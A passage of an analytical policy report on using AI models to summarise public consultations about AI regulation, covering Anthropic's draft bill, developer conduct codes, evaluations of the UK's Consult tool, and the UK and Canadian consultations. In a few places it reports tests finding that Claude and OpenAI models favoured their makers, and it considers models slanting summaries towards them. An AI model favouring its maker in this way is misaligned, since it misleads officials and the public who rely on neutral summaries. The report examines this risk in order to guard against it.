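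To obtain such a block, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

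Parts of the draft concern the same subject as the invented rule. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it would override some state laws on incident reporting, public disclosure and outside evaluation. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The draft's conflict-of-interest clause would let a developer pay its evaluator only if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought this was too weak without licensing, because evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

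Hashim argues that the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety and is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. But Hashim also says the draft has better provisions on company security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research. Those provisions would impose duties on Anthropic too, so self-interest does not explain the whole draft.

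Anthropic says lawmakers wanted to see what its published policy ideas might look like as a bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and rejects it as missing the central problem. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that its clause on overriding state law was too broad. Amodei said Anthropic would support federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum standard, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

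Under conflict-of-interest law, an official with shares in a company must step aside even if the official's advice would have been excellent. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, whichever account of its motives is right, because it has a financial stake in AI law and a detailed position on it, while public bodies such as the EU's recruitment office use its models.

By early March 2026 President Trump had barred Anthropic from all government business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026), and Democrats in Congress were promising to contest the ban. The draft bill is good evidence that a model's maker can have a stake in AI law but, given the ban, it is not evidence that Claude was helping federal agencies write AI rules at the time.

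There is also no evidence that Claude drafted the bill. Congressional offices that received it from Anthropic's staff knew whose proposal it was. If an aide then asked Claude to compare it with the FRONTIER Act, the aide might treat the answer as neutral research, even though Anthropic makes Claude. Section 208 would not apply, since it covers the executive branch, and the aide could use the chatbot without a new federal contract.

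### What the developers promise

Some developers have published documents on how their models should behave. Of these, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution comes closest to a conflict-of-interest rule. It allows Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own behaviour could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, it says Anthropic's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

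This is more specific than anything in the American, European or British staff-use rules. When summarizing the 4,000 comments, Claude would have to report demands for stricter duties on Anthropic as fully as it reported objections to them. The exception should not apply even though a summary that led to a strict rule might cost Anthropic money, because that cost would come from the government's decision rather than from misconduct by Claude.

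The constitution also compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people with opposing politics. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. That would help when parties disagree over AI regulation, but it would not necessarily correct an assumption they share, such as an exaggerated view of AI's economic promise.

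OpenAI's Model Spec addresses favouritism by restricting the model's goals. In its editions from late 2025, a model must not make it a goal of its own to earn revenue for OpenAI, avoid shutdown or gather resources. Models should also be objective by default and not steer users towards an agenda. A preference for OpenAI that arose by accident in training might not count as a goal, so the objectivity requirement would have to cover it.

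Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions address models that have their own aims, but they would not stop an obedient model from describing Microsoft's preferred policy too generously. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

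Anthropic's constitution likewise gives high priority to human oversight of AI, mainly meaning people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down a model. It also rules out helping anyone, including Anthropic, to seize power illegitimately. A model that deliberately slanted a briefing to weaken AI regulation would at least breach the constitution's honesty requirements. But the clauses on oversight give little guidance on ordinary policy advice that happens to favour lighter regulation, since such advice is neither resistance to shutdown nor a seizure of power.

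The companies wrote all of these commitments themselves and can change them. Enforcement is mainly internal. A company trains its models to follow the document, tests them and corrects the problems it finds. Outsiders can also test the models and publish the results. Betley and colleagues found that Claude's answers to investors tilted towards Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to give Anthropic no special weight. But such a finding does not give a government any legal remedy.

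An agency could make a developer's promise enforceable by writing it into the purchase contract. It could then demand a correction or end the contract after a breach. M-26-04 already gives US agencies a similar remedy through its truth-seeking terms, but it does not require vendors to disclose their stake in policy. Consumer protection law might apply if a company knowingly made false public claims about its models, but a company that had stated an aim and fallen short of it would be in a much stronger legal position.

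The agency would also need to know which promise covers the model it is buying. Anthropic wrote that its constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that orders a customised model could therefore get one that the published promise does not fully cover.

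## Evaluations of the United Kingdom's consultation tool

Consult, the British government's tool for sorting consultation answers, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Incubator has tested it on several real consultations. The results show how often the tool and an official sort the same answer differently, and give some indication of whether those differences skew the counts in one direction.

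### How Consult works

DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's entry in the public register, describes a chain of requests to a language model. With the steps that officials carry out, the process runs as follows:

1. The software adds context to the consultation question, usually from a summary of the consultation's aims.
2. The model labels each free-text answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
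3. The model reads the answers in batches, grouped by that label, and proposes themes for each batch.
4. The model merges similar themes into one list and rewords any that take a side.
5. Officials read the list with some example answers, and can add, merge, split or delete themes.
6. The model assigns each answer to the themes it fits, and gives a reason.
7. Officials use a dashboard to see how often each theme appeared and to open the original answers.

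Neutral theme names keep opinions out, but they can also hide disagreement. In the invented consultation on AI incident reports, a theme called "reporting deadline" would include both people who want the three-day deadline cut to one day and people who want it extended to thirty. The agree-or-disagree label would not always separate them, because both groups might support the rule as a whole.

The record, dated 14 May 2025, lists the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI makes and Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. The Incubator did not train the model further, and neither company can see the answers. The record shows no later update, so Consult may now run on a different model.

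Because civil servants built the tool, DSIT answered "No" to the template's question about external supplier involvement, and OpenAI appears only in the technical details.

DSIT warns that commercial models may have biases from their training data and that their reasoning is opaque. It lists race, gender and socioeconomics as examples of sensitive topics, and its main safeguard is to have experts in each department assess the output. The tool's code is open source, so an outsider could run the same steps with another company's model.

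### Precision, recall and F1

The Incubator reports Consult's performance as an F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. For a single theme, precision is the share of the answers the tool filed under the theme that really belong there. Recall is the share of the answers belonging there that the tool found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot get a high score by filing every answer under every theme.

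Suppose 10,000 people respond to a consultation on AI and 4,000 of them ask for stricter rules. Three tools with the same F1 score could report very different totals:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correctly filed | Wrongly added | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| B | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 2,667 | 0 | 2,667 |
| C | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

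Tool A's total is correct only by chance, because it misses 800 answers and wrongly adds another 800. Tool B makes fewer mistakes, about 1,333 against 1,600, but all of them are missed answers, so its count of respondents who wanted stricter rules is a third too low. A minister would read that 40%, 27% or 60% of respondents wanted stricter rules, depending on the tool.

The reported total equals the true total multiplied by recall and divided by precision. If a tool's F1 score for this theme were 0.76, it could report anything from about 2,450 to about 6,530. Most tools will be far from those extremes, but the F1 score alone cannot rule them out.

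The Incubator calculates an F1 score for each answer across all the themes, then averages the scores. In its example, a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in an answer and Consult finds only A and B, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of two-thirds and an F1 of 0.8. The score would be the same whichever theme Consult had missed. A tool that always missed "stricter rules" could therefore score as well as one that missed "stricter rules" and "lighter rules" equally often.

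### The Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures

Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on regulating procedures such as lip fillers. It drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which four Scottish officials worked on the list of themes over several rounds. Six reviewers then divided up the answers to the six questions, with one person checking each answer. The reviewer saw the themes Consult had chosen beside the answer and changed them if necessary. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

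The reviewers started from Consult's choices, so one who clicked "save" without thinking counted as agreeing with the tool. Reviewers spent longer on long answers and changed Consult's choices on more of them, so they were not just clicking through. But the score probably overstates how often an official working from scratch would have chosen the same themes.

An earlier test, completed in November 2024, seems to have avoided this problem. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and DSIT treated a senior adviser's reading as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them between 70% and 73% of the time. The advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, in about 2.5% of cases, and Consult made none. DSIT tested an early version of Consult, so the result is weak evidence of how the current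 version would perform.

Makinson and colleagues give the full counts for one of the Scottish questions. Consult found theme A in 318 answers and theme B in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, A had 250 and B had 329, so B replaced A as the most common theme. By the reviewers' standard, Consult had overcounted A by 27% and undercounted B by 16%. The errors did not cancel out, even though the researchers thought Consult had done particularly well on this question.

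The evaluation concludes that the effect on the rankings was negligible. That is fair across the six questions, since most themes moved by about one place or less, and this question's top three themes only changed order. But a minister may well care which view came first. The table identifies the themes only by letter, so readers cannot tell whose view Consult exaggerated.

Consult was also poor at identifying ideas that were not on its list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". In the AI consultation, a person who proposed a duty to report near misses might be recorded as giving no reason.

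The officials were partly responsible for these gaps. They later found that the tool's original long list contained most of the missing themes, and said they should have trusted it more.

### The Independent Water Commission

The Independent Water Commission (2025), a review of the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence. Consult sorted responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

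The evaluation compared Consult with two groups of human reviewers. Consult's F1 score was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government concluded that the tool was at least as accurate as people, but the scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, because there was no agreed correct answer.

The government also reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, and that the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The Incubator's summary of the evaluation, in *Insights*, confirms that at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult for 83% of responses. It does not include the 55% figure, which comes from the government's press release.

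The two percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to find a match and each human group had one. A fairer figure, also in the summary, is the 64% to 69% of responses for which reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged. This is still higher than the 55%, but by much less.

These numbers also suggest that Consult was probably wrong on roughly 5% of responses. If 64% and 69% are the rates for the two groups, both groups matched Consult on about 50% of responses (64 + 69 − 83). The groups matched each other on 55%, so on about 5% they both rejected Consult's themes and chose the same alternative. A summary could be badly slanted if those responses all concerned the same demand, or hardly affected if they were scattered. The published figures do not show which was the case.

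Consult's lead over the humans may also be partly due to the test's design, because the reviewers again seem to have started from Consult's suggestions. If two reviewers each kept 70% of the suggestions and changed the other 30% in their own way, each would agree with Consult 70% of the time but with the other reviewer only about half the time, even if every change was an improvement. The tool would lose this advantage if reviewers tended to make the same corrections.

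The Commission describes a narrower use of Consult than the government's press release, which suggests that the tool processed every response. More than 96% of the responses came through four campaigns. The Commission analysed two of these campaigns, with 4,146 responses, separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent in other formats.

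A ministry that handled the AI consultation this way would have an expert read OpenAI's forty-page response and a model sort the public's answers. This makes sense because a long legal argument is hard to reduce to a theme. But any slant in the model would then affect what the minister heard from the public but not from the companies.

### The test on disability benefits

The largest test used a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions in two phases. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked each answer, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second, one reviewer checked each answer, and Consult's F1 score against the reviewers was 0.816.

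The Incubator concluded that Consult's results matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' results matched each other. Policy experts had given further feedback on the themes between the phases, though. Clearer themes would probably have helped the human reviewers agree more too, but nobody measured their agreement again.

In a separate test on answers from a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 against each other. In the second phase it scored about 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging, but such a large change makes any comparison across the phases doubtful.

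This was also the first live test to look for bias. The Incubator compared Consult's performance on answers from people who said they had a disability or health condition and people who said they did not. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815, and reviewers marked answers as fitting none of the themes at almost identical rates. This is good evidence that Consult did not misread disabled people's answers more often. However, the comparison would not detect a tool that dropped objections to benefit cuts equally from both groups' answers.

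The same method could detect that problem if the Incubator grouped people by what they wanted instead of who they were. According to DSIT's record, the tool already sorts answers into agreement and disagreement, but those labels would need checking first.

The reviewers added themes more often than they removed them (19,047 times against 6,498), as they had in Scotland (1,671 against 763). By their standard, Consult misses themes more often than it wrongly includes them, which makes it more like tool B than tool A. The ranking would still be right if Consult missed every theme at the same rate, but the Scottish counts for themes A and B show that the rate sometimes differs between themes.

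### Directional error and consultations about AI

None of the published tests measured whether Consult's mistakes favoured one side of a policy debate, or the maker of its model. The ranking comparisons come closest, because a theme would move up or down the list if reviewers consistently corrected it. In the benefits test, only 4 of 140 themes moved by more than two places, which is reassuring about the most common views. But the comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. Among the 4,000 answers on AI incident reports, a proposal from 150 people would fall below that threshold.

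None of the tests used a consultation about AI. The closest in subject was DSIT's call for evidence on digital inclusion, which received 800 responses. The tool's theme-finding software helped officials identify the main themes faster, but they still had to read every response to write the full report. The most obvious candidate for a test was the government's consultation on copyright and AI, but the government did not use AI to analyse it.

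Outside government, *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) tested a different model-assisted method on public worries about AI and work. It recovered 16 of the 22 themes in authoritative reports by analyzing Reddit posts. Some of the other six may not have come up on Reddit. The comparison shows whether a method can find the main concerns about AI, but not whether it counts them fairly.

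The tool's good results on water or cosmetic procedures are weak evidence of how it would perform on AI policy. OpenAI has no obvious stake in who regulates cosmetic procedures, so a model's preference for its maker would have had little chance to affect those results. A consultation on AI rules would contain plenty of criticism of OpenAI, and the company's models showed favouritism in Finke and Casper's tests.

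The F1 scores also don't directly measure how good the list of themes is, because the tests measured how well Consult assigned answers to an existing list. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four companies' models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four were 93% to 96% accurate at judging whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when they had to name the main arguments themselves, they produced from 137 to 237 different themes on average. The labels differed more between models than between differently worded prompts to the same model, although some of this may be due to vocabulary.

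When the researchers gave the models an expert-written list of themes, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues think the list hid those disagreements without settling them. In a smaller test on 40 comments, a human reader revised their labels after seeing the models' suggestions, and often wrote a description that no model had offered.

Consult's designers partly address this problem by letting officials edit the list of themes. In Scotland, for example, officials split a general theme on protected characteristics into a separate theme for each characteristic. But an official is more likely to improve a theme on the list than to notice one that is missing. Comparing two companies' models would help with the list as well as individual answers.

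*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a different safeguard. The paper's software analysed 4,322 submissions on a planned EU law on digital fairness and attached at least one exact quotation to every topic it recorded. An official can quickly see whether the quotation supports the topic, which makes false additions easy to catch. But a missed topic leaves no quotation to check, and by the reviewers' standard, Consult misses topics more often than it adds false ones.

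### The case for Consult and the 2027 rollout

In May 2025 the UK government estimated that Consult could save officials about 75,000 days of analysis a year, which cost £20 million in staff time (*Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*). Departments that hire outside consultants pay up to £100,000 for each consultation, according to the Incubator's project page, *Consult*. Scottish officials said the tool let them start sooner on working out what the responses meant for policy.

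The estimate assumes about 500 consultations a year, and the September 2026 drive against unnecessary consultations may reduce that number. The UK government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* limits formal consultations to cases where statute or fairness requires one or there is another good reason to hold one. In *Policy Squared?*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) doubts that the change will narrow the legal duties to consult much, so the number may fall only slightly.

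Much of the saving also depends on officials reading fewer responses. The government said in the same May 2025 press release that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without manually reviewing every response, although officials would still check the themes and the sorting through the dashboard. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds an answer, the 22 hours of checking in the water review would cover about 3,400 answers. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking every answer, but were wary of trusting the output with no human checks.

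The government's other main argument for Consult is consistency. One Scottish official said the tool "takes away the bias", because analysts bring their own preconceptions to the answers. The evaluations partly support this, since two people reading the same answer often choose different themes. A department that rejects Consult and relies on human analysts would therefore still have some inconsistency.

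However, consistency is a disadvantage if the tool is consistently wrong, because a single model's errors may not partly cancel out the way those of twenty officials with different preconceptions will.

The Incubator and the innovation charity Nesta discussed Consult with 144 members of the public over 18 sessions. Participants strongly supported the tool and welcomed its built-in human oversight.

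Even a tool that classifies every response correctly will misrepresent public opinion if many of the responses are fake. The Department of Health and Social Care classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping as fraudulent and generated by bots, according to *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026). Almost all of these opposed restrictions on vapes, and the department excluded them from its analysis. If it had included them, a tool with an F1 score of 1 would have reported overwhelming public opposition.

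Demand for Consult already exceeds capacity, and departments have had to join a waiting list ahead of the full rollout in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). The newest evaluation of Consult on the Incubator's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, is the one on digital inclusion from September 2025. The list does include a 2026 evaluation of the Incubator's tool for digitising planning records.

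## Cases in which governments used or barred AI in making AI policy

Since ChatGPT came out, the British and Canadian governments have each held a consultation on AI policy that drew a little over 11,000 respondents. British officials themselves read every response to a consultation on copyright and AI. Canadian officials gave the public's answers about a national AI strategy to language models from four companies, and put some of the models' text into the published report.

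### Eighty officials and 11,520 responses

AI developers train their models on books, music and pictures, many of them under copyright. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the UK government asked the public whether developers should need permission to use these works. It preferred an exception to copyright law that would let developers use a work unless its owner had opted out. According to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and the rest by email.

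After the consultation closed, the government promised that a human would read and analyse every response "without the use of AI or other automated tools". DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) describes how officials kept the promise. The Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright, formed a taskforce of about 80 policy officials and analysts already working on the subject. Each had an average of 144 responses to read. For each question, they noted the themes in the answers and whether people were for or against. They also recorded more complicated proposals and checked that they were interpreting responses consistently.

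The online respondents overwhelmingly rejected the government's preference:

| Option | Share of online respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

The remaining 1.5% chose none of the four. Human reading probably made little difference to these figures, because the survey apparently asked people which option they preferred, and a spreadsheet can count those answers. Reading matters more for ideas that were not on the list, such as the narrower exceptions several respondents proposed for activities like research, which the taskforce recorded. In its Scottish trial, Consult was weak at picking up unlisted ideas.

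The promise also created a lot of work where it achieved least. More than 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers that interested organisations had handed out, and an official learns very little from reading many copies of the same letter. Simple software could have grouped identical letters without giving any AI company influence over the result, but the promise excluded "other automated tools" as well as AI.

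It applied only to reading and analysis, so an official could have complied with it and still asked a model to draft the government's reply or estimate what each option would cost. There is no evidence that anyone did.

### Who asked for the promise

It is unclear who asked for human readers. Two days after the consultation closed, members of the House of Lords questioned a minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, about the responses. Hansard's *Thursday 27th February 2025* (2025) shows that they raised compensation for artists, digital watermarks and pressure from the United States, but did not ask whether people or AI would read the responses. One member complained that the technology secretary had been happier to meet AI companies than the creative industries.

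The next month Kyle and Nandy (2025), then the secretaries of state for technology and culture, wrote to the chairs of two parliamentary committees that had sent a submission. They promised to review all responses carefully but did not say how officials would do it. In its progress statement, DSIT does not name anyone who asked for the commitment.

*Sifting replies to UK consultation on AI and copyright* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 7 July 2025, more than four months after the consultation closed, that a government spokesperson had said officials might not use AI tools on the responses. The only reason the government gave was that officials felt it might not be appropriate. The word "might" suggests that the government had not yet made a firm promise.

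"Appropriate" could refer to several concerns. Many respondents were objecting to AI companies using their work without permission, and might have resented having a model process their objections. Officials might have doubted that a model could handle long legal arguments. Or they might have been concerned that Consult ran on a model from OpenAI, which would gain from a broad copyright exception. Only this last concern would involve treating a model's maker as an interested party, and nothing the spokesperson said shows that officials had it in mind.

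DSIT's general position makes that explanation less likely. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* reports that, when asked about the government's reliance on big technology companies, the department said its use of AI "in no way limits our ability to regulate it". It compared itself to the National Health Service, which it said both buys and regulates medicines. The comparison is a fair answer to the concern that a government will regulate its suppliers too leniently, but a poor one for consultations, because AI can be used to summarise public views on its own regulation and medicines cannot.

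Human readers can have a stake in the result too. The 80 officials worked for a government that had announced its preferred answer. But they reported that only 3% of online respondents agreed with that answer, so it is hard to argue that they slanted the count in their employer's favour.

### A promise about one consultation

The promise looks like a one-off. DSIT describes it as a commitment about this consultation, and the government went on using AI for others. In the same year, the UK government publicised the time and money that Consult had saved on the review of the water industry. That review was not about AI, so officials could in principle have had an unwritten rule against using models on AI consultations. But the AI Playbook, the AI Knowledge Hub's short principles and the policy on which tools need a public record contain no rule against it. They would have allowed the taskforce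 to use Consult, while calling for human validation and a published record.

A consultation on "digital replicas", which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice, would be a better test. After the March 2026 report, the government confirmed that it would hold one that summer, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. Many of the same artists and AI companies would have reason to respond. If officials also read those responses without AI, it would suggest that the promise was becoming regular practice. Different ministers may make that decision, since the page for the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* consultation now labels it as being under the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government".

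The responses did affect policy. In January 2026 Lisa Nandy told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it had been a mistake to start with a preferred option, and Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Peter Kyle as technology secretary, said much the same (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Two months later the UK government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and fast changes in AI and in other countries' laws.

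Officials' reading of the responses therefore contributed to a decision that matters a great deal to AI developers. But with 88% on one side, a model would have had to misread a huge number of responses to obscure the result. Whether a person or a model reads the responses would matter far more in a consultation that split 52 to 48 or asked only open questions.

### Canada's four models

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for AI policy, held a public consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025 to prepare a new national AI strategy. It asked 26 questions, all open-ended, and received over 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 people and organisations. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who together wrote 32 reports, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*.

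ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the full report on the results, describes how the department processed this input. Survey software called SimpleSurvey identified keywords, topics and the mood of each answer. ISED also built what it calls a classification pipeline, in which AI models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. The models were Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The experts' reports went through the same process.

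All four makers had a stake in the answers. One question was how Canada could get "more and stronger AI industrial champions", and Cohere is an obvious candidate. Others concerned regulation, which would affect all four companies, and "sovereign" infrastructure, meaning computing under Canadian control. If Canada wants to depend less on foreign technology, it may buy less from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

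Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, also sat on the task force, in the group on safe AI and public trust, so Cohere's model may have helped to summarise her advice. ISED disclosed its use of the model and Pineau's membership in different parts of the same report, but did not comment on the overlap. There is no sign that the summary gave her advice special treatment.

Using models from competing companies could have been a good safeguard. If Google's model filed an answer under "support for Canadian companies" and Cohere's filed it under "fear of an AI bubble", a human reviewer would know to check that answer. But ISED does not explain whether the models checked one another's work or did different jobs. If one model cleaned the answers and another sorted them, each could introduce its own slant, with no second model's output to compare against.

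### The human checks

ISED reports that people reviewed the work at several stages and "validated and refined" the models' analyses. Canadian research experts from outside the department commented on the method and suggested a way to use the task force's reports to help find important minority opinions. Staff from ISED's AI Accelerator, an internal group, helped design and oversee the project.

The reviewers also made sure that the pipeline had a success rate of at least 90% in assigning answers to "specific intents", which seems to mean the particular points people were making. ISED does not define success or report how many answers people checked. It also does not say whether they saw the model's choice before making their own. Seeing the model's choice first probably inflated the agreement in Consult's trials.

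If the rate applies to individual answers, as many as 6,460 could be under the wrong theme. That many scattered mistakes would hardly change a general summary. But the pipeline would also have met the threshold if all 6,460 were demands for strict regulation filed under a milder theme, such as "building trust". The threshold measures whether answers fit the list of themes. It doesn't cover the quality of the list or answers that the models altered or dropped while cleaning the data.

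Officials could have detected a slant in the models' sorting by checking a modest sample. Suppose they sorted 1,000 random answers themselves and found that the models had put 100 in the wrong category. If the errors were random, about 50 would make the public look more favorable to AI than it was, and about 50 would make it look less favorable. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. ISED may have done such a check, but it published no figures on the direction of the errors.

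People could even have read all 64,600 answers. At the Scottish reviewers' pace of 23 seconds an answer, this would take about 410 hours. Answers about AI strategy are harder to review, and the Scottish reviewers were correcting suggestions instead of starting from nothing. But even if each answer took ten times as long, each member of a team the size of the British taskforce would need only about 52 hours.

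Canada's ISED describes its approach as months faster than traditional methods. It published its report in February 2026, less than four months after the consultation closed, while Britain's DSIT took nearly ten months to publish its first figures. Part of that difference must have other causes, because the British government was also holding talks with both industries and working to a timetable that Parliament had set.

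### Text taken from the models

ISED used the models' output to draft its report, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly". The report says that the pipeline was able to produce high-level summaries in plain language, then repeats this immediately in almost the same words, so the final edit was not very thorough. It does not mark which passages came from a model.

Because of this, readers cannot tell who was responsible for a particular choice of words. For example, in the section on helping Canadian AI companies grow, ISED reports that "skepticism runs deep" and that many people warned of an AI bubble. The conclusion says "Opinion was clear that scaling domestic champions requires tailored growth supports", and ends by mentioning a preference for sustainable growth over hype. The second version is more favourable to Cohere. A model might have produced it, but so might an official trying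 to fit eight subjects onto one page.

ISED told readers more than most governments would. It named all four models and their makers, whereas the British Playbook only recommends indicating that AI has created some content. Readers of ISED's report could therefore see that companies with an interest in the strategy had supplied the tools.

### What the claim about Treasury Board guidance implies

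ISED states that its methodology, data science and use of AI "conform to" the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance on the responsible use of AI in government. If that is right, the guidance lets a department use models to summarise public views on AI policy and publish some of the models' text as its own, even if the models' makers have a stake in that policy.

The texts support this reading. The directive on automated decisions would not apply to a summary of views on a national strategy, and the guide on generative AI is mostly about how departments should manage the risks. In describing its method, ISED mentions no impact assessment, the main step that voluntary compliance with the directive would have added.

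The claim is limited as evidence because ISED was judging its own work and does not mention a review by the Treasury Board. It is also easy for a department to claim it has met a general duty to manage risks, and hard for anyone to show that it has not. The claim does establish that the department in charge of Canada's AI policy, with its own AI specialists involved, saw nothing in the guidance to stop it. Britain's rules would not have stopped DSIT either. Officials and ministers in the two countries chose to treat similar consultations in opposite ways, and neither government had a rule that required its choice.

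### Counting words

ISED published the task force's reports and a dataset of the public's answers, which allowed outsiders to check the summary. ISED had written that people were divided between optimism and scepticism, but not how many were on each side. The news site BetaKit tried to supply those numbers.

BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries contained language about AI's economic benefits and 34.6% contained language about its harms. The journalists took four themes from the government's summary: economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms. They used SketchEngine, an AI-assisted program, to find common terms in the answers, edited the lists by hand, and counted the words with a short script.

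The method is simple and easy to repeat, but it counts the subjects people mentioned rather than their opinions. It treated "privacy" and "ethics" as signs of concern about harm, so someone who wrote that ethics rules were holding back Canadian companies would have counted as worried about harm. Some of the words also appeared in the questions. One question asked how Canadian research could stay "ethically grounded", and many people would naturally repeat the term in their answers. "Ethics" and related words formed the most common word family.

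A gap of one percentage point means little with a method this rough. The near-tie is consistent with ISED's statement that people were divided, but readers couldn't tell from the summary how many people were on each side.

BetaKit also suggested that ISED had exaggerated the public's interest in productivity. Only 21% of entries mentioned it, yet AI adoption, which ISED linked to productivity, came second in the summary. A simpler explanation for that placement is that the summary's eight subjects follow the order of the questionnaire, which officials had set before any model processed an answer. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred it to the published report and data.

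### Checking one AI summary with another

The law professor Michael Geist uploaded all 32 of the experts' reports to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service. He asked both tools for the main themes and areas of disagreement, then compared the results with ISED's summary. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he concluded that the government had softened the experts' advice until they seemed to agree.

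Regulation is the most important example for AI policy. According to Geist, some experts wanted Canada to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI, put Canadian companies at a disadvantage and cover technology that Canada does not control. ISED reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation. Both groups could accept that description, and a minister who read it would not learn that they disagreed.

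The summary treats public funding similarly. Geist writes that some experts thought grants had become counterproductive because they protected companies from the market without bringing them customers, but ISED listed grants among the investments experts considered important. Geist's criticism goes a little too far in other places. ISED did mention slow procurement and the idea that government should be an early customer for Canadian AI, although it did not present this as an alternative to grants.

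One weakness of Geist's comparison is that it used AI to check AI. ChatGPT and one of ISED's four models come from the same company, and either tool could have invented or exaggerated a disagreement. The instructions also differed, since Geist asked for disagreements, whereas ISED describes using its models to "identify common themes". A model asked for common ground tends to find it, so the same model might have produced both summaries when given these different instructions.

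Someone could settle the matter in a few days by reading the 32 public reports, which is much more practical than reading 64,600 answers.

### Undisclosed prompts

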